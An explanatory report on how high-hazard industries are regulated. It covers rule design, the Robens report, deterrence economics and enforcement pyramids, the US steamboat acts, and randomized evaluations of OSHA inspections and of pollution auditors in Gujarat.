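# Inspection and enforcement in the safety regulation of high-hazard technologies

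## What safety laws require and how they are enforced

High-hazard technologies, such as dams, mines, chemical plants, offshore oil platforms, nuclear reactors and airliners, rarely fail but can kill many people or cause very large damage when they do. Industrial countries regulate them through laws that place duties on the firm running the installation, an agency that checks on the firm, and penalties for firms that disobey. Some laws specify technical details such as the grade of steel in a pipe, while others require the firm to run a safe site and let it decide how. Some agencies send inspectors every few weeks, and others inspect mainly after accidents. Since 2024, legislators have faced the same choices over companies that train the most capable AI models.

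Safety duties can differ in three ways: whether they are binding, meaning that a firm can suffer a legal penalty for breaching them; how specific they are; and whether anybody checks compliance and punishes breaches. Asking whether binding duties, backed by funded inspectors and real sanctions, produce safer outcomes than broad principles that firms interpret for themselves mixes all three.

Whether a safety requirement is legally binding often has little to do with how detailed it is. The US pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), helped its industry develop detailed guidance on safety management, but the guidance is entirely voluntary. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act imposes a broad, principle-based duty that is binding. In a single sentence, it requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognized hazards likely to cause death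 or serious harm. Courts can punish firms for breaching a broad duty like this one, while a firm can ignore even a precise rule for years if no inspector comes.

### Four ways to write a rule

*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (National Academies, 2018) classifies safety rules by two distinctions. The first is whether a rule requires a means, such as a particular action, or an end, such as a particular result. The second is whether it targets one link in the chain of causes behind an accident (micro) or the risk of the accident as a whole (macro). The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which sponsored the study, had wanted a comparison of "prescriptive" and "performance-based" regulation, but the study committee concluded that both labels are misleading.

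A dam could be subject to all four kinds of rule. A rule that the owner must test the spillway gates every spring is micro and concerns means. A rule that the spillway must be able to pass a flood of a stated size is also micro but concerns an end. A rule that the owner must run a documented program for finding and ranking everything that could breach the dam concerns means, but is macro because it covers the whole problem. A duty to keep the dam from failing is macro and concerns the end itself. The table gives plant examples from the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, the chapter that sets out the scheme.

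| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Detailed rule, often called prescriptive: install a particular type of valve | Outcome standard, often called performance-based: keep sulfur dioxide emissions below a set level |
| Macro | Management-system rule: establish and carry out a safety management program | General duty: design and maintain the facility to prevent releases of hazardous substances |

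Most of what people call principle-based law belongs in the bottom row. Management-system rules require no particular performance, although regulators often call them performance-based because they let firms choose their own valves and procedures. A refinery with an exemplary risk-management program could explode and still have complied with the rule that required the program.

Real regimes combine all four approaches. PHMSA requires pipeline operators to protect steel pipe from corrosion with a low-voltage current, a remedy that works nearly everywhere. To prevent bursting, it uses a formula for the maximum safe pressure, and designers can meet the limit by adjusting the steel, wall thickness or fabrication. The risk of damage from diggers and plows depends on who lives and works near the line, so the agency requires each operator to write its own prevention program. Operators are also liable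 for spills and explosions. Small gas utilities told the committee that they liked detailed rules because they had few engineers to work out what to do, while large operators preferred the freedom to decide for themselves.

### The Robens report and the general duty

Most modern general-duty law descends from the 1972 report of a British committee led by Lord Robens, a former chairman of the National Coal Board. The committee found nine groups of safety statutes, nearly 500 sets of regulations under them, and several inspectorates with overlapping jurisdictions. It complained mainly that Britain had too much safety law. It also said that people at work had come to see safety as the government's job, and that the rules always lagged behind changes in machinery. The committee wanted one statute with a few broad duties, codes of practice in place of many of the regulations, and primary responsibility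 for safety placed on those who create the risks and those who work with them.

Parliament adopted most of this in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. An employer must ensure the health and safety of its workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", which British courts take to mean that it must adopt a precaution unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Exposing people to risk is itself the offense, so the state can act before anyone gets hurt. In its table, the National Academies committee groups general duties with liability and treats both as taking effect after the harm. The British duty fits this grouping a little awkwardly because it can take effect beforehand, provided that an inspector visits.

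Robens proposed keeping inspectors. The 1974 act led to a single Health and Safety Executive, whose inspectors can order a firm to fix a fault by a deadline or to stop dangerous work immediately. Other countries copied the model, including New Zealand, whose 1992 act was in force when the Pike River coal mine exploded in 2010. Copying the duties into law costs a legislature almost nothing, but it has to fund the inspectorate every year.

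The report had critics from the start. Robens blamed apathy for many accidents and assumed that managers and workers had broadly the same interests. Theo Nichols and Pete Armstrong, two British sociologists, argued in *Safety or Profit* (1973) that workers took risks because they were under pressure to keep production going. If they were right, a law that relies on firms to regulate themselves relies on the source of that pressure. This disagreement matters more for the choice of regime than the wording of any duty, because it concerns how far a regulator can trust an unsupervised firm.

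### What broad rules demand of inspectors

An inspector can check a detailed rule with a list, for example by confirming that a required valve is installed. To check a management-system rule, the inspector has to read the firm's risk analysis, judge whether it is any good, and find out whether people on the site do what the document describes. The National Academies committee's main condition for using such rules was that a regulator should consider whether it has the staff and skill to audit and enforce them, and whether firms have the capacity to comply. If either is missing and the regulator cannot create it, the rules will probably achieve less than the regulator hopes.

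PHMSA's auditors use a 132-page manual for large gas transmission lines, and they examine operators' records and interview staff. State inspectors, whose skills and budgets vary widely, oversee local gas networks. PHMSA wrote them an 11-page form of about 50 mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether the operator's written procedures include a method for ranking threats. An operator could pass with a well-written plan that nobody follows. PHMSA struggles to hire and keep good auditors, partly because private firms pay more. Canada's pipeline regulator reported that a single audit of an operator's management systems could take nearly a year.

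When there is little checking, paperwork can replace safety work. The offshore industry calls this "pencil-whipping", which the National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* (2018) describes as extensive documentation with little relation to practice. The same chapter cites 1998 research which found that some small firms handling hazardous chemicals moved stock off site to stay under the threshold for regulation. Part of that stock ended up in unsafe storage, so the risk increased even though the firms looked compliant.

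The committee acknowledged that nobody has shown which design works best. It wrote that claims about the merits of each type are too often anecdotal, and that systematic research comparing them across different problems and conditions is lacking. It knew of only one study that could support a causal claim for management-system rules. Lori Bennear, an economist at Duke University, compared more than 30,000 US manufacturing plants in states with and without laws requiring pollution-prevention planning. Plants in states with planning laws cut their toxic releases by about 30 percent relative to the others, but after six years the difference was no longer statistically significant. This is decent evidence that compulsory planning can change what firms do, and some evidence that the effect wears off. But the study covered routine pollution, so it doesn't show whether planning prevents explosions.

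### The arithmetic of deterrence

Why would a firm obey any of these rules? The standard economic answer, which Gary Becker worked out for crime in general in 1968, is a comparison. Breaking the rule saves the firm some amount S. There is a probability p that somebody detects the breach, and a penalty F if they do. A firm that cares only about money complies when

p × F > S.

In a hypothetical example, a chemical plant can save $400,000 a year by neglecting its pressure-relief valves. Inspectors visit one plant in five each year and notice this fault on half of their visits, so the annual chance of being caught is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. If the fine is $1 million, the expected penalty is only $100,000, and the plant gains by neglecting the valves. The legislature can remove that gain by raising the fine above $4 million, or the agency can inspect every plant every year with inspectors who catch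 the fault nine times in ten. More frequent and more thorough inspection would raise the expected penalty to $900,000 even with the same fine.

Raising the fine looks like the cheaper option, and the same reasoning suggests dropping routine inspections altogether. The state could wait for an explosion, which no firm can hide, and then make the firm pay for all the harm. Suppose the neglected valves add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an explosion that would do $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2 million a year, five times the saving from neglecting them, so a firm that expected to pay in full would maintain its valves.

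Now suppose that the firm's total assets are $200 million. It cannot lose more than that, so the threat amounts to an expected loss of 0.001 × $200 million, or $200,000 a year, which is half of what the firm saves by neglecting the valves. The firm therefore neglects them, and a larger statutory penalty would not change its decision. Insurance can also weaken the threat by limiting the firm's loss, as can the legal caps on liability that often apply to nuclear accidents and oil spills.

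The calculation also fails for a rich firm that misjudges its own risk. If the company has $2 billion to lose but its managers believe that neglecting the valves adds only a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, their expected loss is again $200,000, and they neglect the valves, this time in good faith. They will rarely learn otherwise from experience, because almost every year passes without a disaster. According to the National Academies committee, managers may also be complacent because they discount disasters that are unlikely to happen during their own tenure.

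Inspection partly overcomes both difficulties. An inspector can penalize a firm for a bad valve before it causes an explosion, so the fine can be small enough for the firm to pay. Managers do not have to estimate the odds of an explosion correctly, since they only need to know that the valve will fail inspection. An order to stop work is effective even against a firm with no money. All of this depends on the inspector being able to recognize a bad valve and on the rule being clear enough for the finding to withstand a challenge.

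### Climbing the ladder of sanctions

The formula assumes that every firm is calculating, but many are not. Some managers would fix a faulty valve as soon as somebody pointed it out. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite started from the fact that a regulator seldom knows on the first visit which kind of firm it is dealing with. It therefore risks causing resentment and lawsuits by fining a firm that is willing to comply, or wasting advice on one that is cheating.

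Their solution was a series of increasingly severe steps, which they drew as a pyramid. The regulator begins with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's license and finally revokes it. The regulator moves to a harsher step when the firm refuses to comply and returns to a milder one when it cooperates. Most cases should end at the milder steps because the firm knows that the regulator can revoke its license and believes that it would.

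A firm's belief that the agency will escalate its sanctions is fragile. An agency that can only send a warning letter or close the site will hesitate to close a large employer over a moderate fault, and the firm can guess this. Escalation also takes repeated contact, so an agency that visits a site once every five years has hardly any opportunity to escalate. At high-hazard plants there may be no time to escalate gradually, so inspectors need the power to stop dangerous work on the first visit.

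Under management-system rules, punishing a firm harshly for missing targets in its own safety plan gives it a reason to write a less ambitious plan. The National Academies committee raises this risk but offers no general solution. A regulator could perhaps judge the quality of the plan as well as whether the firm follows it, but that again takes skilled auditors.

### American steamboats, 1838 to 1871

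Steamboats were the first technology that the US federal government regulated for safety, and their regulation was an early test of both weak and strong inspection. Boats on the western rivers used high-pressure boilers and competed on speed, and some boilers burst. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826, and several other states followed. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, these laws did almost nothing because each covered only travel within its own state.

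In April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. That July, Congress passed a steamboat act that required owners to obtain a license, for which the boat had to be inspected. But district judges picked the inspectors, and the act never defined a safe boiler. It required "suitable" lifeboats but didn't specify how many. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the *Washington University Law Review*, reports that the judges knew little about boilers and that the act barred anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats from serving as an inspector, which ruled out many of the people who did know. Some inspectors approved what others refused. When the *Henry Clay* was wrecked on the Hudson in July 1852, it had about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. The surviving officers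 were later acquitted of federal manslaughter charges.

Congress passed a much tougher act 33 days after that wreck. It listed the permitted boiler materials, required inspectors to test boilers with water under pressure, limited working pressure, and fixed the number of lifeboats. Pilots and engineers had to prove their competence and hold a license. No passenger steamer could get its papers until it met the act's requirements, so the sanction applied before the voyage. Bernhardt (2008) recounts in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* that the act created a new federal inspection bureaucracy and reformed the corps of engineers who ran the boats.

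Seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the act, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. In *The New Steamboat Law*, a letter published in Scientific American, a man who had campaigned for the act claimed that no passenger had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries in the first seven months after it took effect. He had reason to present the act favorably, and seven months is a short time.

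Better evidence comes from Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, who assembled new figures on explosions, deaths and river traffic in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*. They found that the 1852 act dramatically reduced explosions at first, but the 1838 act did not. They also found that boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning, before either law, and they suggest that federally supported research into boiler technology may have done more for safety than regulation did.

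The contrast between the two acts supports competent inspection against a definite standard, but it cannot show which change improved safety, because Congress changed the standards, the inspectors and the licensing of crews all at once. The 1852 act also did not prevent the worst disaster. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, carrying more than 2,400 people and a badly patched boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed over 1,700. The rules already forbade running a boiler in that state, but enforcement was still largely left to local officials and was patchy and in places corrupt. In 1871 Congress put inspection under a central authority with uniform qualifications for inspectors.

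### Why the effect of a regime is hard to measure

The *Sultana* explosion in 1865 killed more than twice as many people as the seven explosions that came before the 1852 act, so any death count for the period after the act depends on whether it includes the *Sultana*. Congress also acted after an exceptionally bad run of accidents, and such a run is usually followed by a better one even without a new law. Because safety laws often follow disasters, simple before-and-after comparisons tend to make them look more effective than they are.

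Modern high-hazard industries have far fewer accidents than the river steamers did, which makes it harder to tell from accident records whether a safety law has worked. If 100 plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe in any year, together they should have about one per decade. A new law that halves the risk raises the chance of a decade with no catastrophe from 37 percent to 61 percent, so such a decade would be unsurprising with or without the law. Even an analyst who knew the old rate exactly would need about 200 years of records to have a four-in-five chance of confirming the improvement at the usual 5 percent level of significance, and the plants, the technology and the law would all change many times in that period.

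Regulators therefore look for more frequent events to count, such as precursors. These are near misses and faults that did little harm but signal the risk of a large accident, such as a gas leak that did not ignite. Norway's offshore safety regulator combines several kinds of precursor into one index, which suggested that the likelihood of a major accident had fallen by about half over a decade. The National Academies committee noted that major accidents were too rare to confirm this estimate, and that nobody could tell how much of the fall, if any, was due to regulation. It considered precursor data useful for spotting trouble, but perhaps too loosely linked to major accidents to serve as an enforceable standard.

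Everyday injuries are even easier to count, and researchers can compare thousands of workplaces within a few years. But falls and crushed fingers have different causes from explosions. The committee observed that an offshore operator can lower its injury rate with little discernible effect on the conditions that lead to a fire or a capsizing.

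## Randomly assigned workplace inspections in the United States

Everyday workplace injuries happen often enough for researchers to measure how inspections affect them, although they are a poor guide to explosions. The best measurements come from the United States, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, and its counterpart in California have chosen some workplaces for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson studied both agencies' random inspections. They published the California results in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (2012) and the federal results eleven years later.

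### Why ordinary comparisons mislead

Federal OSHA made about 36,000 inspections in fiscal year 2015. More than half were unplanned, and most of those followed a fatal accident, a complaint or a referral. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to have more injuries than uninspected ones, and a researcher who simply compared the two groups might conclude that inspections cause injuries.

Comparing the same workplaces before and after an inspection causes the opposite error, making inspections look more effective than they are. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) followed workplaces whose injury rates had put them above OSHA's threshold for priority inspection. Their average rate fell from 19.1 cases per 100 full-time workers in the first year to 9.5 four years later, although only about 30 percent of them had received a planned inspection in between.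 Rates were falling everywhere, but much of the drop was probably the usual recovery after an unusually bad year. Looking only at the inspected workplaces would have made it appear that inspections had halved injuries.

A third problem is that employers keep their own injury logs. Inspectors who find gaps in a log make the employer fill them, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even while real injuries fall. In an extreme case, which Levine (2012) described in testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled in the late 1980s after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records.

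Random selection solves the first two problems. If chance alone decides which workplaces are inspected, the selected and unselected groups should contain about the same share of dangerous sites and of sites recovering from a bad year. Any later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the inspections. Random selection doesn't solve the record-keeping problem, because only the inspected employers have had their logs corrected. Researchers also need injury data that an inspection does not affect.

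### The California study

California's agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection from 1996 to 2006. Levine and his colleagues studied 409 of them, all single-site firms with at least 10 employees. They paired each with the uninspected firm in the same industry and region that was closest to it in number of employees. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than employers' logs, because an inspection doesn't change a firm's incentives for recording claims.

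Injury rates at the inspected firms fell by 9.4 percent relative to the controls, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly 2 to 18 percent for injuries and 8 to 51 percent for costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined.

The researchers also looked for damage to the firms and found none. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had disappeared, against 5.6 percent of the controls, a difference that could easily be chance. The estimated effects on employment, payroll and sales were all slightly positive but not statistically significant. The confidence interval for employment excludes a fall of more than about half a percent. The interval for sales runs from a loss of 8.4 percent to a gain of 8.8 percent, so the study could have missed a fairly large loss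 of sales.

Levine told Congress that the study was a randomized controlled trial, the "gold standard" for evaluation, but a US Department of Labor review rated its causal evidence only "moderate". The researchers knew which firms Cal/OSHA had randomly selected but not the full pool, so they had to build a control group by matching. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited, and the control group may have included selected firms that were never inspected. The reviewers were still confident that inspections caused at least part of the improvement, because the two groups had similar injury levels and trends beforehand. Their criticism is fair, since the study is much better than a general comparison of inspected and uninspected firms but falls short of a true randomized trial.

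### The federal lottery

The federal study used OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting program, which ran from 1999 to 2014 and directed inspectors to workplaces with high injury rates. Each year the agency surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. Most of OSHA's 81 area offices could not inspect everything on their lists, so an office would enter the number of visits it could manage, and software would pick that many of the listed workplaces at random.

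Inspectors arrived unannounced, told the managers that the site's injury rate was high, walked through looking for hazards, and discussed what they found. If they found violations, OSHA sent a citation a few weeks later, usually with a fine. It often reduced the fine for employers who had fixed the violations immediately.

In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) analyzed the lists from 2001 to 2010. They counted a workplace each time it appeared, which gave them 16,141 listings, of which the lottery had picked 6,977. They counted serious injuries, meaning those that kept a worker away from work for at least a day. They posted their analysis plan publicly before looking at the results. To choose their statistical model, they ran 500 simulations with invented lottery results, for which the true effect had to be zero, and looked for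 the models whose estimates most reliably came out at zero.

Workplaces picked by the lottery later had about 3.5 percent fewer serious injuries than the others, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. This difference understates the effect of an inspection, since by four years after the lottery inspectors had visited only 78 percent of the selected workplaces and had also visited 28 percent of the unselected ones, often because a later year's lottery had picked them. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 percent.

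Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the evaluation, summarized it more cautiously. It used the results from the original analysis plan, which showed 3 percent fewer injuries at workplaces selected for inspection and 4 percent fewer at those actually inspected, or 0.8 injuries prevented. The p-value was 0.07, so a difference this large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100 if inspections had no effect. The foundation called the finding "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". The 4 percent estimate is conservative because it does not adjust for unselected workplaces that were inspected anyway, which explains part of the gap between 4 and 9 percent. The safest reading seems to be that the effect lies between these two estimates.

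Unlike the California study, this one relied on injuries that employers reported to OSHA. An inspected employer might keep fuller records afterwards, which would hide an improvement, or conceal injuries to avoid another visit, which would exaggerate one. When the researchers excluded every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for bad record-keeping, the estimated reduction in injuries from being selected for inspection rose slightly, to about 4 percent. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check can't detect concealment that OSHA never caught.

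Even on the lower estimate, inspections look cheap compared with the injuries they prevent. Arnold Ventures put OSHA's cost at about $3,400 per visit. In the online appendix to their study, Johnson and colleagues valued a serious injury at about $53,500, counting medical bills, lost wages and other costs. At that value, preventing 0.8 injuries is worth about $43,000 and preventing 2.4 about $128,000. Neither figure subtracts what employers spent fixing the hazards, which the researchers did not measure.

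### Workplaces just above and below the threshold

Li and Singleton studied the same federal program using the threshold for the primary list instead of the lottery. A factory with 14.1 cases per 100 workers might qualify for inspection while one with 13.9 did not, although the two were otherwise nearly identical. If injuries are later abruptly lower just above the threshold than just below it, the inspections probably caused the difference.

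Many workplaces above the line escaped inspection, and a few below it got one. Crossing the line raised the chance of a planned inspection by 22.7 percentage points. To find the effect of an inspection itself, the researchers divided one jump by the other:

effect of an inspection = change in injury rate at the threshold ÷ change in inspection rate at the threshold.

The injury rate was about 0.4 cases per 100 workers lower just above the threshold. Dividing this difference by 0.227 gives a reduction of about 1.8 cases per 100 workers for each inspection, or around 20 percent of the rate at workplaces near the threshold. These figures count injuries that led to days off, restricted duties or a job transfer. The reductions were smaller and not statistically significant for all recorded injuries, or for only those with days off.

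The threshold estimate of 20 percent is more than double the lottery estimate of 9 percent, but the two studies conflict less than this gap implies. When Johnson and colleagues applied the threshold method to their own data, they got about 22 percent. They point out that this estimate covers only workplaces near the threshold and injuries one year later, whereas their lottery estimate covers about five years. Li and Singleton may also have overstated the effect a little. They matched injury records to inspection records by name and address, and estimated that they missed about 17 percent of the inspections. Missed inspections make the denominator in their calculation too small and the estimated effect too large.

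The studies disagree more seriously about how long the benefit lasts. Li and Singleton found it only in the first calendar year after the inspection cycle. Their estimates for one and two years later showed a slight increase in injuries, but were too imprecise to rule out a continuing benefit. The lottery researchers found an average reduction in injuries over five years, and the California firms were still doing better after five years. Since lotteries give the more reliable comparison, some lasting effect is more likely than not, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on one inspection to reduce injuries for five years.

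The consulting firm Summit, whose design Cave, Dieterle and colleagues (2017) described in *Evaluation of OSHA’s SST Program Using a Randomized Controlled Trial Design*, also evaluated the program for the Department of Labor, and its result is another reason for caution. According to Li and Singleton, Summit used the threshold method on the survey data collected in 2007 and found a small effect that was not statistically significant. Li and Singleton got the same result when they restricted their own sample to that year, so detecting effects of this size requires many years of data.

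### Inspections without penalties

The lotteries cannot separate the effect of a visit on behavior from the effect of a fine, because OSHA drew the inspections at random but not the fines. Most of these inspections ended in a fine. At Li and Singleton's threshold, inspections rose by 22.7 percentage points and penalties by 15.7, so about seven in ten of the extra inspections led to a fine. The fines were modest, averaging $6,156 per inspection in 2009 dollars.

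Other researchers have tried to separate them by comparing inspections that ended in penalties with those that did not. Emile Tompa and colleagues systematically reviewed this research in the American Journal of Industrial Medicine in 2016 and found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. Christina Mischke and colleagues concluded in a 2013 Cochrane review that inspections probably reduce injuries in the long term, but that the size of the effect is uncertain.

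The finding about penalties fits the deterrence calculation, but fines, unlike the inspections chosen by lottery, are not assigned at random. Inspectors fine the workplaces where they find violations. A workplace with no violations has less to fix, so its injuries would probably fall less after a visit even if fines made no difference. Cooke and Gautschi, for example, reported in 1981 that citations cut working days lost to injury by 23 percent at plants with more than 200 workers, but Li and Singleton suspect that some of this drop was plants recovering from a bad year. The reviews give good reason to doubt that a regulator can rely on friendly visits alone, but they don't establish how much of the benefit comes from the fine.

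Workplaces also did not respond to a greater chance of inspection unless an inspector came. Among workplaces that the lottery had not selected, Johnson and colleagues compared those just above the threshold with those just below it. Being just above it raised the chance of an inspection within two years by about 31 percentage points, but these workplaces had no fewer injuries afterwards than those just below. A warning letter had no measurable effect either. OSHA mailed one to every workplace whose injury rate exceeded a lower cutoff, and Li and Singleton found no improvement at that cutoff.

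This result is weaker evidence against deterrence theory than it appears, because managers had little way of knowing that their odds of inspection had gone up. OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on the list, and it usually changed the threshold from year to year. Even a manager who knew would have had little reason to act, since a 31-percentage-point increase in the chance of an average fine of $6,156 raises the expected penalty by only about $1,900, which would not pay for much safety equipment.

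### Press releases about violations

Firms did respond when they could see another firm's punishment. In 2009 OSHA began sending local newspapers and trade publications press releases about workplaces with large fines, generally $40,000 or more. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used that cutoff much as Li and Singleton had used theirs.

After a press release, other workplaces improved their compliance and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much. At $3,400 each, those inspections would cost about $700,000, while a press release costs almost nothing.

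Publicity still depended on inspectors, because OSHA could publicize a violation only after an inspector had found it and the agency had imposed a large fine. Each release made one inspection affect many other employers. Johnson's evidence suggests that these employers improved to avoid costly reactions from their own workers, and the American Economic Association warns in its summary of the study that weaker unions and the decline of local news may reduce the effect.

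### How many inspectors there are and where to send them

OSHA has few inspectors for the number of workplaces it covers. The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, counted about 740 federal inspectors in its 2025 *Death on the Job* report, or about 1,800 including those in state agencies. Johnson, Levine and Toffel note in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) that OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1 percent of workplaces a year. Even among the workplaces on the priority lists, inspectors reached only 16 percent between August 2010 and September 2011.

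Johnson and colleagues used the lottery data to estimate how much OSHA could gain by improving how it chose workplaces to inspect. The agency ranked workplaces by injury rates from two years earlier, so it sent many inspectors to sites where injury rates had since returned to normal. The researchers instead trained one machine-learning model to predict how many serious injuries each workplace would have without an inspection, and another to predict how many an inspection would prevent. They trained the models on half the workplaces in the lottery and tested them on the other half, and repeated this with 250 random splits.

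OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending the same number of inspectors to the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most injuries. Targeting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well, and it is easier to explain to the employers inspected. The researchers estimate that better targeting could have prevented up to 16,000 more injuries over the decade, a benefit worth nearly $1 billion. These figures come from a simulation, since OSHA never ran the program that way. The simulation assumes that employers would not change their behavior because of the new rule. The lack of a response to the threat of inspection supports this assumption, at least while employers don't know their odds of being inspected.

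### Injuries and catastrophes

All of these researchers counted injuries that workers suffer one or a few at a time. Of the 16,141 federal listings, more than half were in manufacturing, about a tenth were nursing homes and only four were in mining. The California firms were small, with 34 employees on average. The researchers could not tell from either sample whether inspections prevent rare disasters.

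This limit is more serious because OSHA put workplaces on its target list when many of their workers were getting hurt. A chemical plant with corroded relief valves but very few falls would have stayed off the list, and a model trained to predict injuries would also have ranked it low. OSHA has a separate process safety rule for such plants.

The experiments give some reason to think that managers fix hazards when an inspector finds them, and that the repairs don't usually ruin the firm. A manager might treat a corroded valve the same way as a missing machine guard, but replacing the valve may mean shutting down the plant for a week. No randomized experiment has tested whether an ordinary inspection and a $6,000 fine would be enough to make a firm do that.

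## Pollution auditors and extra inspections in Gujarat

Many regulators leave some checking to private auditors, whom the inspected firm usually chooses and pays. This arrangement, called third-party certification, saves public money but gives the auditor a reason to please the firm. Between 2009 and 2011, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran two field experiments on polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. One changed who chose and paid the auditors, and the other increased the number of government inspections.

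### Auditors hired by the plants they audit

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, but it had too few staff to visit all of the roughly 20,000 plants it was responsible for. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from a funder of the research, traces the audit system to a lawsuit that farmers brought in 1995 over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit.

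The court tried to keep auditors honest by requiring the board to recertify them every two years and barring firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But each plant still picked its own auditor and negotiated the fee. Auditors and plant managers told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. The average plant paid about $480, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about $800. At those prices, many auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

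The board thought the reports were too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. An industry association then asked the court to abolish the audits, partly because the board never followed up on them. TaxGuru reported that the judges refused and told the board not to let the data "collect dust in the archives of its office".

### Changing who chooses and pays

For the first experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, took all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire private auditors. They randomly put 233 of them under a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

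- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter about $700.

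Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73 percent were in a narrow band just below it. The colleges' engineers found that 59 percent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

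The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution when the researchers assigned and paid them than when the plant did. This is strong evidence that the auditors had been responding to their incentives, because it rules out that the new system had only attracted more honest firms.

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so it is less clear which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers doubt that any single change would have been enough. A well-paid auditor whom nobody re-checks could still take a bribe, for instance, and one who depends on the plant for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

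### Cuts at the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, engineers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that ran the fieldwork, gives a 28 percent reduction for air and water pollution combined, but the journal article reports no clear fall in air pollution.

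The estimate also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were real, because the same plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were also high. Their argument seems reasonable, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

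The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The cuts came from plants so far over the limit that they could pollute much less and still break the law. These plants also risked the harshest penalties if their pollution was reported honestly. When the board acted against a plant, it threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10 percent of cases if the plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, and in more than 70 percent if it was more than ten times over.

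The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and that the cleaner air and water were worth $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive, partly because they counted only the equipment that plants bought to reduce pollution, not the cost of running it.

### Twice as many inspections

The second experiment, which ran at the same time, concerned the board's own inspectors. J-PAL's project summary, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, reports that the researchers randomly chose 481 of 960 highly polluting plants for extra visits and left the other 479 to the usual routine. Each chosen plant was due at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The chosen plants received more than twice as many inspections as the comparison group.

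Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that plants receiving the extra inspections only slightly increased their compliance.

In the summary published with their replication data, Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak effect of the extra inspections to where the inspectors went. The board normally concentrated on the plants it thought were dirtiest, visiting some of them up to ten times a year while half of all plants received less than one visit. The experiment assigned its extra visits at random, so inspectors found fewer extreme violators on them. Another obvious explanation is that the extra visits led to no additional punishment. Duflo and colleagues confirm that the plants were no more likely to incur a penalty, but they don't attribute the weak effect to this.

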